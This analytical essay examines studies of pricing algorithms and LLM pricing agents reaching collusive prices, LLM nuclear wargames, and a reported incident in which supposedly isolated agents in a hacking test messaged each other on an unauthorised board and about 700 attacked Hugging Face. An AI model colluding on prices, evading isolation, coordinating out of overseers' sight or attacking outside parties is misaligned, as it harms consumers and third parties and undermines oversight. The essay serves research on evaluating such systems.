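The data are good evidence that the software weakened competition, but they don't show how. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulation. Assad and colleagues' January 2021 draft found that margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, which supports this explanation. However, the draft's data end in December 2018, so if most stations adopted in mid-2017, the data include only about six months of higher margins.

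The stations may instead have bought their software from the same supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one outside developer, a2i Systems. If two rivals use the same program, it could coordinate their prices directly, or its designer could have written a rule that works well for both. In either case, neither station's program would have to learn anything about the other's. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they can't observe which software competitors use, and recommend that authorities carry out a census to find out.

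The software's better demand predictions could also raise margins without collusion, but they are unlikely to explain most of the increase. In the 2021 draft, stations with no competitor in their postal area saw no significant change in margins, and better predictions should have helped those stations too. Another possible explanation, which Assad and colleagues take from a model by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, is that competition between pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion.

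The speed of learning casts some doubt on the first explanation. A station that changed its price ten times a day would make 3,650 changes in a year, less than half a percent of the 850,000 periods that the simulated programs needed to learn. Commercial software trains on past data before use and probably learns more efficiently, so it could still have learned to punish price cuts, but not by the slow trial and error that Calvano and colleagues simulated.

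The faster responses to price cuts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Assad and colleagues used speed of response as one of their measures for identifying adopters. Their method would therefore tend to find stations that had become quicker to respond, whatever the reason. But this selection effect can't explain why stations responded faster to cuts and not to rises, which is what we would expect from punishment.

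#### How well the simulation did

The field data show an effect in the same direction as the simulation. Programs raised margins when they competed with each other, but not when they competed with a seller that didn't use the software.

Comparing the sizes of the increases is less informative. In the simulation, each product cost 1 to make and sold for about 1.47 in the one-round equilibrium. When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78, which raised the margin by about two thirds. The German figure of almost 40% is of the same order, but this is probably a coincidence. The simulated figure depends on demand numbers that Calvano and colleagues chose for convenience, and German stations may not have been fully competitive before they adopted the software.

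The size of the real effect is also uncertain. For markets with two stations that both adopted, a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues reported an increase of 28%, and the 2021 draft reported 38%. The average effect on a station was 9% in the 2021 draft and about 15% in the later version, which used four measures instead of three to identify adopters. The effect was positive in every version. A simulation with invented payoffs is unlikely to settle the size of an effect that researchers have struggled to measure even with detailed records of real prices.

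The simulation made no forecast about Germany at all. It named no market, date or margin, so German prices couldn't have proved it wrong.

### Language models as sellers

A seller can now ask a language model to set its prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that earlier learning programs were unlikely to pose a collusion threat in practice because they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. A language model, however, needs no training in the market and can follow instructions in ordinary language.

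Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that LLM agents setting prices quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to collude. In the August 2026 version, they report that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war, and that the results extend to auctions. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply, instead of setting prices, and divided the market between them.

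These results remove the main practical objection to Calvano and colleagues' simulation, that its programs took too long, but the size of the effect is still hard to predict. Fish and colleagues found that small, apparently innocent changes in the prompt's wording substantially affected how far prices rose. An estimate from one prompt may therefore not hold for another, as with Chen's measure of favouritism, and every seller in a real market writes its own prompt.

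Field data may soon become available. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint Anthropic has published for building shopping and merchant agents with Claude. Based on the German study, researchers should collect prices from markets where none, some or all of the sellers use such agents. They should also record the model, its supplier and the prompt, because the cause of the German increase is still disputed for lack of this kind of information.

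When the seller is a pricing program, researchers can also test the program itself instead of a model of it. Calvano and colleagues note that a court or competition authority could obtain a company's program and run it in a simulation of its market. Clark and Ershov suggest doing this before a company uses the program, and flagging any program that responds to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. Neither test would be possible with a human manager. But the test would have to include the program's actual rivals, because Calvano and colleagues' programs lost most of their ability to collude when they were matched with new opponents. If the program uses a language model, the test would also need the seller's exact prompt.

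### Language models and experts in the same wargame

Simulations are harder to test against international crises, because crises are rare and no two are alike. One substitute is a wargame, in which people play decision-makers in an imagined conflict. Researchers can give the same wargame to language models and compare their choices with those of the human players.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared national security experts with models from that period in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and offered 21 possible actions. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended on the model.

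The researchers sometimes asked a model to write out a discussion among team members, and sometimes asked it directly for the team's decision. This choice also affected how aggressive the simulated teams were and how many actions they took. The discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and the models couldn't reproduce the effects of a player's background or personal preferences.

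Agreement on half of the actions is of limited use for prediction, because someone who gave these models a new crisis wouldn't know which half of their answers to trust. A model's answers also vary with the method, so it has no single answer to compare with the experts'. And the experts were playing a game in which no lives were at stake, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that a model could predict leaders' decisions in a real crisis.

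### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a more elaborate game. He ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in which each player led one of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

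Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from about 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that side knew about the accident.

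At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of nuclear threats against the other side's homeland. Two games reached all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats also did little to deter opponents, who stepped back only 25% of the time after an action at the nuclear level.

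The tournament shows that these models can bluff, escalate and use nuclear weapons in a game, which counts against assuming they will always choose restraint. Several of Payne's stronger conclusions need more support.

Two games, about 10% of the total, reached all-out war, but only one (5%) would have done so without the accident rule. In one of the two, Gemini chose all-out war. In the other, neither model chose it, but the program applied the rule and raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum. Accidents happen in real conflicts too, but Payne set their probability in the game, so the 10% partly reflects his choice.

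Payne also reports that deadlines transformed GPT-5.2, which won none of its four games against other models without a deadline and six of eight with one. If its six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance of all six being in games with a deadline would have been only 3%. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. As Payne acknowledges, the design therefore can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate them.

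In other cases, the result may have come from the prompt. According to power transition theory, a rising state may attack because it fears losing its chance. Models reasoned about windows of opportunity in every game on this theme, which Payne counts as strong support for the theory. But Claude's reasoning refers to a statement in the scenario that "this opportunity may not come again". If the model was repeating its instructions, its reasoning provides no independent support for the theory.

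The claim that credibility can speed up a conflict rests on very few games. When Claude played itself, both sides treated each other's threats as credible, and the game reached nuclear use by turn four. Both sides also treated threats as credible when GPT-5.2 played itself, but that game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Credible threats can therefore accompany either escalation or restraint, but these two games can't establish which is more likely.

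#### Why there is no record to check

Nobody can check Payne's rates against real nuclear wars between great powers, because none has happened. The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945 against a country that had none. Payne notes that every crisis between nuclear-armed great powers since then has ended without nuclear use. He suggests this may reflect luck as much as a firm taboo, since crises that ended in nuclear war would have left a very different record.

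The record can still rule out some claims. Suppose history contains five crises as severe as the ones in Payne's games. If each had a 95% chance of nuclear use, the probability that all five would end without it is about three in ten million, so Payne's figure can't describe human leaders in comparable crises. But all five would end without nuclear use 59% of the time if the chance was 10% per crisis, and 95% of the time if it was 1%. Five crises are too few to distinguish between these two rates.

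The course of a crisis gives researchers more to compare than its ending does. To end the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and quietly removed its own missiles from Turkey. Payne's models made no concessions in 21 games, so they did not reproduce this kind of settlement. Researchers could also compare the models' threats, mobilisations and retreats with those in the many crises that involved only conventional weapons. Having people play Payne's game would show whether the high rate of nuclear use comes from the models or from the rules.

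Human behaviour matters less if the purpose is to learn how models would act as advisers. Payne writes that defence ministries are already exploring AI for crisis decisions, though nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The test should resemble the model's intended job, because a model that recommends options to an official, who may reject them, is in a different position from one that commands a state alone. The test would also have to use the model that the ministry intends to deploy, since Payne's three models behaved very differently from each other.

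### When agents change the game

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood, writes that about 1,200 agents were running in separate environments. They were supposed to be isolated, but according to METR's figures, as reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. The incident breaks three assumptions that most of the models above share. The list of actions wasn't fixed, because the agents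 found a way to communicate that the test didn't include. The players weren't known in advance, because agents that were meant to work alone formed a group and targeted an outside company. The agents also didn't act as a single player, because about 500 didn't join the attack, and a LessWrong discussion of the report quotes a passage about one that decided not to take part at all.

A table of payoffs for Blue and Gold can't produce an event of this kind. If the only choices are to flood the queue or show restraint, no agent can open a private channel to the other society, and no third company can become a victim. Adding these options after an incident helps with the next simulation, but the designer will still have left out others. An open environment such as Emergence World gives agents more room to do something unexpected, but it allows fewer runs and leaves causes less certain.

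Designers can use both by letting a few societies run in an open environment to find out what agents try to do, then building a small game around the behaviour that matters and repeating it many times. In either case, the program should record every attempted action that the rules don't allow. Many simulations would reject such an action as an error and ask the agent to choose again, which removes the evidence that the agent was looking for a move outside the game.
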